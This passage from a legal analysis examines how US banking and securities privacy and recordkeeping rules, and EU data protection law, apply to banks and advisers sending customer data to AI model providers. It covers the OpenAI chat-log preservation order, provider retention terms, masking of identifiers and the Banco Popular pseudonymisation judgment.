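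Providers are developing ways to avoid this. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests and gives the company only the type and severity of an alert. Its staff can't see the content even when the system flags it. Anthropic announced safeguards that can keep monitoring data in storage the customer controls, after what *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes as pushback from business customers. As these systems become available, a provider will find it harder to argue that its staff need to read loan files.

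**Aggregate usage statistics** are the easiest to justify. Regulation P doesn't protect aggregate information, or data without personal identifiers, if it doesn't identify a consumer. The number of prompts a bank sent in March isn't NPI, and neither is the share that concerned late payments, although the provider has to process NPI to calculate that share. According to a copy of OpenAI's privacy page kept by ConductAtlas, the company may run business data through classifiers partly "to better understand how our services are used", and the results describe the data but don't contain it.

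Strictly speaking, that processing uses Ruiz's information for the provider's benefit. It is hard to see how this harms her if the provider keeps only a total, and a regulator would have higher priorities. A bank that wants certainty can permit such statistics in the contract and forbid the provider to keep any that could identify an individual borrower.

### Is a contracted provider only a tool?

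Screening prompts for abuse is arguably part of running a model responsibly, and so part of the service the bank bought. The best argument for this view is that banks already send customer data to printers, payment processors and cloud hosts, all of which run security checks and keep operating records. Regulation P allows "usual, appropriate or acceptable" methods, and it lets recipients make further disclosures needed for the job, including some to their own affiliates. If every virus scan and usage count needed a separate legal basis, a bank could hardly outsource anything. Anthropic describes itself as a processor that handles business customers' data on their behalf, following their instructions.

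The opposing argument relies on the wording of the reuse limit, which ties each use to the activity for which the provider received the data. Being "ordinary" in the provider's industry isn't enough. A printer doesn't study the letters it prints to learn how to write better ones, and a tool doesn't choose which customers' files to examine more closely. Anthropic's terms for its most capable models allow it to retain prompts for safety reviews despite an earlier promise of zero retention, although it has offered some customers a temporary exemption. A company that can make that decision has purposes of its own. The law already allows it to use borrowers' data for those purposes if the bank tells its customers and lets them refuse, or gets their consent.

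The second argument should win on training, because otherwise almost any use could count as part of the service. A provider can nearly always claim that more data will improve it. The first argument is better on automatic screening, which happens while the provider is doing what the bank asked and need not involve keeping any information about the borrower. Human review falls between these two cases. A bank can defend it if the contract limits review to specific signs of abuse and a few authorised people, but a general right to browse prompts would be difficult to reconcile with the reuse limit.

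### What regulators have said

Federal Reserve staff said in 2001 that a company servicing loans for a lender can't give borrowers' information to an unrelated shop for marketing. The servicer can share it with its own affiliate, but the affiliate may use it only as the servicer could. By the same reasoning, the limit would still apply if a model provider passed prompts to a sister company's research team.

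Neither Regulation P nor those answers address whether improving a service, or policing it, is part of providing it. More recent statements don't settle the question either. The FTC staff's 2024 warning was about broken promises, so it wouldn't decide what Regulation P allows a provider that made no promise about training. The OCC's November 2026 framework only gives examiners points to consider.

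The CFPB could settle much of this by adding two examples to the reuse rule, one about training and one about a provider's employee reading a flagged prompt. Until it does, a bank's safest course is to list each permitted use in the contract and make sure that clicking thumbs-down on a response doesn't authorize any others.

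## How long chat logs are kept: the ChatGPT preservation order and brokerage records

Even if a contract requires a model provider to delete prompts after 30 days, a court can order the provider to keep them. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright suit unrelated to banking gave OpenAI such an order, which affected many of its customers. Securities rules may also require brokers and investment advisers to keep the same chats for years.

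### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI products. Other news publishers also sued. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because an answer that reproduced an article would be evidence of copying, and they objected that OpenAI was deleting some of them.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May, she directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re* OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation). The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or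 a privacy law might require it.

In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that her order forced it to disregard legal, contractual and regulatory commitments to its users, including businesses. She declined. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also left the order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

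That inference is plausible for someone using a chatbot to get round a newspaper's paywall, but it has little to do with a mortgage lender's software submitting tax returns, which the order also covered. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to the API without a zero-data-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. So were API requests under zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored data from them to preserve.

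The order therefore covered a loan officer's personal account, as well as the paid API account of any lender that had vetted OpenAI and signed its standard business contract.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty to save new logs on 26 September 2025. But OpenAI agreed to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, many of them small news sites. The agreement sets no end date for either commitment.

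OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. The April start makes sense even though the order was issued in May, because a prompt from mid-April would have been due for deletion in mid-May.

### The demand for millions of chats

While OpenAI kept the data in locked storage, the publishers also asked for copies of older chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to 20 million, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business (the new name for Team) and API customers.

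OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026 and rejected the argument that production would invade users' privacy. OpenAI says that it has complied, after using a process intended to remove or mask personal information, and that access controls limit what the Times can copy or print.

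None of these users was a party to the case. OpenAI acknowledged in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that people entrust it with files and payment information. If Ana Ruiz's loan officer had pasted her file into a personal ChatGPT account in 2024, that conversation could have been in the sample, and her bank would probably never have found out.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models repeating copyrighted books and articles. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright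 Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false".

The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A ruling on fair use may not settle what happens to the stored logs, because the losing side can appeal.

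The law firm commentary *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Duane Morris, 2025) describes both a risk of expansive preservation demands and an opportunity for companies to propose more proportionate ones. A provider can more easily propose narrower preservation if it can already separate business traffic from consumer chats. In January 2025, OpenAI responded to the judge's question about separating data mainly by objecting to a "preserve everything" request.

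### What providers keep now

The 2025 order overrode OpenAI's usual retention periods, but those periods still determine what data exists for a court, a hacker or a regulator to obtain. The ChatGPT periods below are those OpenAI published in 2025. The API and Claude entries reflect 2026 terms.

| Service | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Legal duties, protection from harm, features that store content |
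| OpenAI API with zero data retention | None | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, features outside the term |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days after deletion | Legal duties |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 30 days by default | Safety investigations, legal duties |
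| The same Claude models with temporary zero data retention | None | Classifier results, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement |

A broad harm exception lets OpenAI keep API monitoring logs for longer than 30 days if that is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or any third party. A lender that uses the API therefore overpromises if it tells borrowers that its vendor deletes everything within 30 days.

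OpenAI grants zero data retention only to customers that get its approval and accept additional requirements. A firm that waits for a preservation order before applying may add weeks of prompts to the stored copies while OpenAI considers the request. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which excludes customer content from the monitoring logs.

#### The newest models

Businesses can use the newest models with zero data retention in some cases, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differ. Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026). OpenAI said that its new misuse checks, which show staff only an alert, would let it keep offering zero retention for its most capable models. Its announcement refers to "frontier models" without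 naming GPT-6.2 Astra or any other model, so a bank's contract should name the model the bank intends to use.

Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 a "Covered Model" on 9 November 2026, so the 30-day default applies to it. Anthropic's temporary zero-retention offer includes Fable 5.2, but only for customers' "own internal business applications". An assistant for a bank's underwriters would fit that description, but a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions might not. The offer doesn't mention the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use.

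Anthropic doesn't offer its standard zero-retention term in any workspace where people can use Covered Models. An administrator who enables Fable 5.2 so that two analysts can try it could therefore affect retention for everyone else in that workspace. A bank can avoid this by giving the analysts a separate workspace.

Anthropic intends the temporary arrangement to lead to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an option that lets customers hold the monitoring logs themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic doesn't charge for it, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank had helped shape the safeguards because the industry needs them.

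Holding the chat logs itself would give a bank much more control over access to them. But the bank would then have another set of customer records to secure and eventually dispose of, and a litigant could demand them from the bank directly.

#### Could a court override zero retention?

Zero retention protected the OpenAI customers who had it in 2025 because the order covered only data that would otherwise be deleted, and OpenAI had never logged those customers' data. This protection is strong in practice, but a court could still order a company to preserve data it doesn't normally keep. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 piracy case, a federal court in California ordered the operators of the TorrentSpy website to preserve and hand over log data that their servers held only briefly in memory, even though the operators argued that such short-lived data wasn't stored information.

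A court could apply the same reasoning to prompts, which also pass through a server's memory. But it would have to weigh the cost and the intrusion on privacy, and a bank's loan files would be poor evidence in most suits against a model company, so the risk is small for now. Even so, a bank shouldn't tell its customers that zero retention is guaranteed.

### When the law requires disposal

Unlike the bank guidelines, the Safeguards Rule sets a deadline for disposal, two years after the lender last used the information to serve the customer. There are three exceptions:

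- The information is necessary for business operations or another legitimate business purpose.
- A law or regulation requires someone to keep it.
- Targeted disposal isn't reasonably feasible because of how the firm maintains the information.

The date of last use can be hard to establish for a chat log. Suppose Larkfield's model summarised a borrower's tax return on 2 June 2025, and the loan closed that month. If nobody used the return again, the two years end on 2 June 2027. But if a servicing clerk asks the assistant about the borrower in 2028 and the software retrieves the old summary, Larkfield has used the information again. Automatic searches of old chats could keep extending the deadline without anyone intending it.

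The business-purpose exception is wide, but a lender should be able to name the purpose. Investigating a suspected fraud would qualify. Keeping logs because they might be useful for testing some future model is a much weaker justification, especially since the rule also requires firms to review their retention policies periodically and minimise unnecessary retention. The feasibility exception suits old backup tapes better than chat logs, which software can search by name or loan number. A lender that designs a new logging system without any way to find one borrower's chats will have trouble relying on that exception.

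Other laws require Larkfield to keep some of this material. Under Regulation B, the federal rule against credit discrimination, a lender must generally keep application records for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. Federal mortgage rules also require the lender to keep evidence for three years that it checked the borrower's ability to repay, so the income summary probably belongs in the loan file for that long. Larkfield should delete a duplicate in a debugging log much earlier, because it adds risk without adding evidence. This is so even though Larkfield could read the exception as covering every copy, since it refers to "information" rather than particular documents.

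### A 30-day promise and an order to keep everything

Suppose Larkfield's contract promised deletion after 30 days, so the provider should have erased the tax return by 2 July 2025. But in May, a court had ordered the provider to stop deleting logs. Larkfield isn't a party to the case and learns about the order from the news.

**Is the account covered?** Larkfield should ask the provider in writing which of its accounts and projects the order affects. In 2025 coverage depended on the product, so a company might have had both an exempt ChatGPT Enterprise subscription and a covered API account. Larkfield should also ask staff whether they have used personal accounts, since it can't get that information from the provider's business team.

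The provider probably hasn't broken its contract with Larkfield by keeping the logs, because providers' deletion promises commonly include an exception for legal duties, such as obeying a court order. If Larkfield negotiated a promise without that exception, it may have a claim for damages, but the provider will still obey the court.

Larkfield did not break the Safeguards Rule by missing the 30-day date, which comes from the contract. The rule allows two years, so the question of a violation arises only if the provider still has the return in June 2027. That could realistically happen, since OpenAI still had an open-ended duty to keep its 2025 logs when the Times case was awaiting judgment in November 2026.

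The exception for legally required retention should cover the provider's copy. The order binds the provider and not Larkfield, but the rule doesn't require the legal duty to fall on the lender. One could argue that a court order is not a "law or regulation", but it would make no sense for the FTC to penalise Larkfield because its provider obeyed a federal judge. Preserving evidence for a court is also a legitimate business purpose.

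The exception doesn't cover copies in Larkfield's own systems. The order requires the provider to keep its logs, but Larkfield must still delete its own on schedule unless it expects to be involved in litigation itself.

While the order lasts, Larkfield's security programme has to account for the possibility that tax returns it expected to be stored for a month may now be stored for years. Larkfield should revise its risk assessment and ask the provider where the copies are, whether they are encrypted and who can open them. OpenAI said publicly in 2025 that it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small, audited team could access it. A similar answer from Larkfield's provider would be a reasonable start.

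Larkfield should also reduce what it adds to the store. It could move to a zero-retention endpoint, run the model locally, or send only the lines of each return that the summary needs. None of these steps would delete the returns already preserved.

Any privacy statement that promises deletion after 30 days needs to be corrected promptly, because the FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. Larkfield can't claim ignorance once it knows about the preservation order.

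If the plaintiffs ask for the loan files, the provider can obey a production order without breaching Regulation P, which allows disclosures in response to judicial process. Larkfield's contract should already require the provider to notify it of any such demand where the law permits. Larkfield could then ask the provider to seek an exclusion for the loan files or, failing that, a protective order limiting who may read them.

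When the order ends, Larkfield should get written confirmation that the provider has deleted the old copies. A news report that an order is over isn't enough, because the earlier logs remained after the duty to save new ones ended in September 2025.

### When brokers and advisers have to keep chats

If Larkfield were a brokerage, deleting a chat after 30 days might violate the detailed Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules on which records securities firms must keep.

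Under Rule 17a-4, a broker must keep the communications it sends and receives "relating to its business as such", including internal ones, for three years. The records must be easily accessible for the first two. Investment advisers registered with the SEC follow Rule 204-2, which covers a narrower range of subjects. It applies to written communications about recommendations and advice, movements of clients' money or securities, orders to trade, and investment performance. Advisers must keep these for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which they made the last entry.

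Neither rule mentions prompts. The content and use of a chat therefore decide whether it counts.

| Chat | Is it a required record? |
|---|---|
| A broker's chatbot answers a customer's question about an account | Yes |
| An adviser sends a client an email drafted by a model | The email is. The prompt and draft are less certain |
| A broker's assistant summarises a client meeting and staff circulate the summary | Very probably |
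| An adviser asks a model to explain a tax term and sends nothing to a client | Probably not |
| A broker's employee asks for help formatting a staff party invitation | No |

The hard case is a prompt that an employee writes while preparing advice. A firm could argue that the employee is using a tool, like a spreadsheet, and that a communication needs a human recipient. Firms also don't generally have to keep every discarded draft of a letter. But the employee has sent text about a client's investments to an outside company and received a written reply. If the reply shaped the recommendation, a regulator investigating bad advice would want to see both the prompt and the reply.

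The tool argument is stronger when the model made minor wording changes than when it suggested what the client should buy. A firm can't sort thousands of chats that finely, so it would be sensible to keep all those connected to client advice. The SEC has fined dozens of firms for failing to keep business messages that staff sent on personal phones, and an adviser who discusses clients with a personal chatbot account could create a similar gap in the firm's records.

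FINRA, the industry-run regulator for US brokers, hasn't settled whether every prompt is a record. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, of June 2024, it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. It has also said that firms are responsible for what they send to the public, whether a person or a model writes it. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests, as good practice, that firms store prompt and output logs and track which version of a model they used and when. The report creates no new legal requirement, but examiners could well ask a firm why it didn't follow the suggestion.

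### One advisory chat, kept and deleted

A firm can keep its own record without asking the LLM provider to retain anything. Suppose Martin Lowe, a client of an SEC-registered advisory firm, writes on 12 March 2026 that he will retire in June and asks whether to sell his bond fund. His adviser, Priya Nair, asks the firm's AI assistant to compare his options.

The request first goes to a gateway, a program on the firm's servers. The gateway saves the complete prompt, including the account holdings that the assistant retrieved, and then sends it to the provider, which processes it under zero data retention and returns a draft. The gateway saves the draft with Nair's name, the time and the model version. Nair changes one paragraph and sends the result to Lowe through the client portal, which saves the final message.

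| Copy | Who holds it | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowe's question and Nair's reply | The firm | After 31 December 2031 |
| The prompt and the draft | The firm | After 31 December 2031, if the firm treats them as records |
| The prompt and the draft | The provider | As soon as it has answered |

These dates are for a firm whose fiscal year matches the calendar year. If the provider kept an ordinary 30-day log instead of using zero retention, it would normally delete its copy by 11 April 2026. A broker's three-year retention period for the same chat would end on 12 March 2029.

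Under zero retention, the model provider keeps no copy of a prompt, so the firm has no backup if its gateway fails to save one. The firm should set the gateway to block any request whose prompt it can't save first. It should also test whether staff can retrieve an old chat in full, including the holdings sent to the model at the time. A link to Lowe's account wouldn't be enough, because his holdings will have changed.

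Even if the provider's log lasted long enough, it would make a poor official record, because a standard monitoring log isn't designed to meet Rule 17a-4. Under that rule, an outside company that keeps a broker's records must meet special requirements, including giving the SEC a written undertaking. Brokers' electronic systems must also either prevent anyone from altering a record or keep an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original.

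A complete archive creates a privacy risk because after five years it might hold every client's retirement plans, health worries and family disputes, all searchable in one place. The firm should limit access to compliance staff and anyone else who needs it, and keep the archive out of the assistant's search index. Otherwise Nair's colleagues could retrieve Lowe's chat by asking an innocent question, as Joe Marsh did with Helen Brandt's file.

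### What Regulation S-P adds

Regulation S-P, the SEC's version of the GLBA privacy and security rules, applies to brokers, investment companies, SEC-registered advisers and some other firms. The SEC amended it in May 2024, giving larger firms until 3 December 2025 to comply and smaller ones until 3 June 2026.

Covered firms must now have a written programme for responding to unauthorized access to customer information. If someone has, or probably has, accessed or used sensitive customer information without authorization, the firm must notify the people affected as soon as practicable and within 30 days of learning of the incident. It doesn't have to notify them if, after a reasonable investigation, it determines that the information isn't reasonably likely to be used in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience.

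Regulation S-P defines sensitive information more broadly than the 2005 guidance for banks, which requires a Social Security number, account number or similar detail. Under the regulation, information is sensitive if its compromise could create a reasonably likely risk of substantial harm or inconvenience. A stolen chat about a client's divorce and hidden money worries could arguably meet that test even if it contained no account number.

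Keeping a larger archive can also increase the number of people a firm must notify after a breach. If the firm can't tell whose information an intruder reached, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information was on the affected system, except people it can reasonably determine weren't affected. A breach of a system holding one month of chats might require 200 letters, while five years of chats could require thousands. Dividing the archive by year or office, with separate access to each part, would help the firm show which chats the intruder couldn't open.

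#### Notice from the model provider

The amended rule defines service providers much as the bank guidelines do, so it covers a model provider even under zero retention. The firm must have policies reasonably designed to ensure that the provider reports a breach of its customer information system as soon as possible, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

If a provider discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has read stored prompts, it should tell the firm by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The firm then has 30 days to notify clients. The firm can arrange for the provider to send the letters, but it remains responsible for making sure they go out.

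The SEC dropped a proposal to require written contracts, so firms have some choice about how to secure the 72-hour notice, though a contract is still the obvious way. Anthropic, for example, says it gives breach notice according to each organisation's agreement and its data processing addendum. A broker should check whether those documents require notice within 72 hours or only require it to be prompt.

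#### Disposal after the record period

Regulation S-P requires firms to take reasonable measures to prevent unauthorized access when they dispose of customer or consumer information. It doesn't require them to dispose of it within two years, and its disposal provisions don't override other laws on keeping or destroying records. Nair's firm can therefore keep Lowe's chat until the end of 2031 without breaching those provisions.

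A smaller adviser registered only with a state generally falls under the FTC's Safeguards Rule instead. That rule's two-year limit does apply to the adviser, but the exception for legally required records should cover advisory chats it must keep under state rules.

Once the record period ends, Nair's firm should delete the chat from the archive, its backups and any search index, unless a lawsuit or investigation requires the firm to keep it longer. A legal hold on Lowe's chats would not justify keeping every other client's. The firm can separate Lowe's chats from the rest much more easily if the gateway recorded a client number with each prompt in 2026.

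## Removing identities before the model is called: Wells Fargo and Banco Popular

Nair's firm stopped its provider from storing Lowe's holdings, but the provider still received them. A firm can also remove names, account numbers and similar details before it sends a prompt, which is called masking. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, says its customer assistant does this. European law uses the term pseudonymisation for replacing such details with codes that the firm can reverse. A court case about Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, shows how far these codes can exempt data from privacy law.

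### How the Wells Fargo assistant works

Fargo is the assistant in the bank's mobile app. Customers type or speak to it to pay bills, transfer money or ask about transactions. VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*, published in April 2025, describes these steps:

1. If the customer speaks, a speech-to-text model transcribes the words locally.
2. The bank's own systems find personal details, partly with a small language model, and replace them with codes.
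3. The bank sends the remaining text to Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, which works out what the customer wants and which things the request mentions, such as a savings account.
4. The bank's software restores the real details, does any calculations and carries out the request.

The bank's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, told VentureBeat, "We're the filters in front and behind." The outside model has no connection to the account systems. It has to recognise that someone wants to move money out of savings, but it can do so without the customer's identity or balance.

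This works because the model's task is so small. Ana Ruiz's loan officer needed a model to read her payment history and explain it, so the history had to be in the prompt. Wells Fargo has that kind of work too. Mehta also described a project in which several AI agents re-underwrote 15 years of archived loan documents, extracting the contents and matching them to the bank's records before a person reviewed the result. VentureBeat doesn't mention masking in that project. Masking would be much harder there, because the software has to read the borrower's income and debts.

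Fargo handled 21.3 million interactions in 2023 and 245.4 million in 2024, more than double the bank's projection. In early 2026, Wells Fargo announced that total interactions since launch had passed 1 billion. These figures don't show how often the bank called an outside model. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Says Convenience and Personalization Drive Adoption of Virtual Assistant* reports that customers also use Fargo for simple tasks such as finding a routing number, which a bank could handle without a large model.

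The privacy claim is harder to check than the volume. VentureBeat reported that no sensitive data reaches the model, but its article relies on one interview and the bank's internal statistics. Wells Fargo hasn't published a list of what it counts as sensitive or a test of how often its filter misses such data. At least one figure in the article also looks wrong. It attributes more than 80 per cent of usage since September 2023 to Spanish speakers, while FF News puts their total at just over 160 million interactions, about 16 per cent of a billion.

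A low error rate could still expose many people at this scale. If every interaction in 2024 had sent one message to the model, and the filter had missed a name or account number in one of every 10,000 messages, Google would have received about 24,500 messages containing identifying details.

### One message before and after masking

Suppose Ruiz writes to an assistant like Fargo. The codes below are invented, since Wells Fargo hasn't published its own format.

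| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| What Ruiz types | It's Ana Ruiz. Please pay $310 from savings account 50718824 towards my loan on Friday. I lost my job at Fenwick Dental in February, so I can't pay it all. |
| After basic masking | It's NAME-1. Please pay $310 from savings account ACCOUNT-1 towards my loan on Friday. I lost my job at Fenwick Dental in February, so I can't pay it all. |
| After stricter masking | Please pay $310 from savings account ACCOUNT-1 towards my loan on Friday. |

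The bank keeps a table that matches ACCOUNT-1 to the real account number, 50718824. The model returns a payment instruction containing ACCOUNT-1, and the bank's software looks up the real number before moving any money.

Basic masking removes the name and account number, the easiest details for software to recognise, but leaves "Fenwick Dental". If that is a small practice that let one person go in February, anyone who knows the town could work out who wrote the message. Stricter masking prevents this by deleting the last sentence of the message. The model can still arrange the payment, but the prompt no longer shows that Ruiz may need help with her loan, which a good assistant ought to notice.

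### How well masking works in experiments

Published experiments on masking rarely use bank customers' messages, for obvious reasons, but several come close enough to be useful.

In *PAPILLON*, Siyan, Raghuram, Khattab and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement similar to Fargo's. A small local model rewrote each user's request to remove private details, sent the rewritten request to a stronger outside model, and used the reply to write the final answer. The requests came from real chatbot conversations that contained personal information. The best version of the system kept answer quality high for 85.5 per cent of requests, but 7.5 per cent of the private information still leaked to the outside model.

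That leakage rate would be far too high for a bank, but those requests were open-ended, and many depended on the personal details in them. A bank's filter has an easier task when it looks for account numbers of a known length and can check names against its own customer list.

Removing every obvious identifier may still not hide the person. In December 2025, Anthropic released interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave some of the interviews with scientists to widely available models that could search the web. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific publications, revealing each publication's authors and, in some cases, which of them must have been the interviewee.

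Scientists publish their work under their own names, so they are unusually easy to find. Most bank customers have less public information about them, though a message that mentions a lawsuit, a house sale or a small business could lead to a public record. The experiment also shows that re-identification no longer requires a skilled investigator.

The best evidence from financial text concerns companies. In *Entity Neutering*, Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and colleagues (2025) had a language model strip identifying details from a million financial news articles, then asked models to name the company and the period. The models failed for about 90 per cent of the articles. For about 90 per cent of those, the model gave the stripped and original versions the same rating as good or bad news.

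So masking did limited harm to a simple task, although the models still recognised roughly one article in ten. A language model has much more information about listed companies than about Ruiz, so their identities are harder to hide. But the task was also one that masking affects little, because a model can often tell good news from bad without the details. Masking would do more harm if the task were to explain why a particular borrower missed a payment.

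### When masked data stops being NPI

Regulation P doesn't protect "information that does not identify a consumer", so a provider's aggregate usage statistics aren't NPI. Neither is "blind data", the rule's term for records without personal identifiers such as names, addresses or account numbers. A table of individual payment histories without those details is blind data if nothing else in it identifies anyone.

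The last condition matters because the three identifiers in the regulation are only examples. The basic version of Ruiz's message contains no name, account number or address, but if the reference to Fenwick Dental identifies her, the message still isn't "information that does not identify a consumer", though a bank might argue that leaving out those three identifiers is enough. The message also arrives from her bank's account with the provider, so anyone who recognises her learns that she is the bank's customer, which Regulation P protects even on its own.

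#### If the bank can reverse the codes

The stricter version is a closer case. No outsider could tell who sent it, but the bank can look up ACCOUNT-1 whenever it likes.

A cautious regulator could say the message does identify a consumer, because it identifies Ruiz to the bank. Regulation P doesn't specify who must be unable to identify the person. Its definition of "collect" also covers information that a firm can retrieve by name or by an "identifying number, symbol, or other identifying particular assigned to the individual". This suggests a code assigned to a customer can be an identifier, like a name.

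The opposing argument is that banks nearly always keep the original data when they remove names from a copy. If keeping the originals made the copy NPI, the exclusion for blind data would cover almost nothing. Regulation P also permits coded data elsewhere. Banks generally can't give account numbers to unaffiliated companies for marketing, but that ban doesn't cover encrypted numbers that the recipient has no means of decoding.

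The second argument is stronger when the bank uses a code once and then discards it. The provider learns that someone wants to pay $310 towards a loan but can't connect that message to any other. A permanent code is riskier. If Ruiz were CUSTOMER-88213 in every prompt for two years, the provider could build a history of her payments, her job loss and her plans, and the code would work much like an account number. No known ruling or guidance applies the exclusion to prompts, so a bank should use new codes for each conversation where it can.

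#### What the bank gains, and what it loses

If a masked message isn't NPI, the bank can send it without relying on any of Regulation P's exceptions. This is a modest gain, because servicing Ruiz's loan already falls under one of them. The more practical benefit is that a hacker who steals the provider's logs gets much less information.

The bank also loses a protection when it masks prompts, because Regulation P's limits on reuse apply only to NPI and wouldn't stop a provider from training on blind data. The contract would have to prohibit that training. A clause that protects only "nonpublic personal information" might not apply to masked prompts, so the contract should cover them explicitly and forbid the provider to try to identify anyone.

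Nor can the bank drop its other safeguards. The table of codes is customer information, and the security rules cover it in full. If the bank buys its masking software as an online service, the company that runs it receives every message before masking and is a service provider itself. And whenever the filter misses a name, the model provider receives NPI after all, so the bank still needs a proper contract with it. (Card numbers have separate rules about truncation and replacement codes.)

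### Banco Popular and the coded comments

European law addresses in more detail who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. The leading decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), which arose from a bank failure.

In June 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular into resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency. It wrote down or converted the bank's capital and sold the shares to Banco Santander. The SRB then had to decide whether the former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It hired the accounting firm Deloitte to estimate how they would have fared in an ordinary insolvency, and invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment.

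People first registered with proof of identity and of what they had owned. Later they answered seven questions through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments couldn't see the registration data. In June 2019, the SRB passed 1,104 comments about the valuation to Deloitte through a secure server. Deloitte saw the codes, but only the SRB could match them to names. The SRB used the codes so that it could later prove it had considered every comment.

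Five people complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data once coded, and in 2023 a lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 4 September 2025.

#### Coded data in the recipient's hands

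The EDPS had argued that coded data is always personal data, for everyone, as long as somebody holds the key. The court rejected this. For the SRB, which had the key, the comments remained personal data. For Deloitte they might not be, on two conditions:

- Deloitte couldn't undo the coding while it handled the comments.
- Deloitte couldn't identify the authors in some other way, such as by checking the comments against other information.

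The court repeated its earlier view that a method of identifying someone doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because the method is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

Coded data can become personal again if its holder passes it to someone else. If Deloitte had passed the comments to a company that could reasonably work out who wrote them, both the transfer and that company's use of them would have involved personal data.

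The court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the SRB couldn't argue that the comments concerned only the valuation. The same reasoning would apply to a customer who complains to a bank's chatbot about a fee.

#### The sender's duty to disclose recipients

The SRB lost on the question that began the case. An organisation that collects personal data from people must tell them at the time who will receive it, or at least the categories of recipient. The court held that this duty depends on what the collector knows, because the duty is part of the collector's relationship with the person. The SRB could identify every author, so its statement should have mentioned Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

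The court reasoned that people need this information when they decide whether to hand over their data, and that they can't use it if it depends on what a later recipient turns out to be able to do.

The case ended without a final ruling on whether Deloitte could have identified the authors. The Court of Justice sent the remaining issues back to the lower court, and the parties withdrew the case on 19 December 2025, according to LaCasse's *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*. An EDPS official told LaCasse that the judgment is still "fully valid and binding". The judgment interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions rather than GDPR, but the two use the same concept of personal data, and the court's case law requires matching provisions to be read the same way.

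### Applying the judgment to a masked prompt

Suppose a bank in Madrid receives Ruiz's message, masks it and sends it to a model provider. The bank has the table of codes, so the masked message is still personal data for the bank, and GDPR applies to its decision to send it. Whether the message is also personal data for the provider depends on what the bank left in and what other information the provider can obtain.

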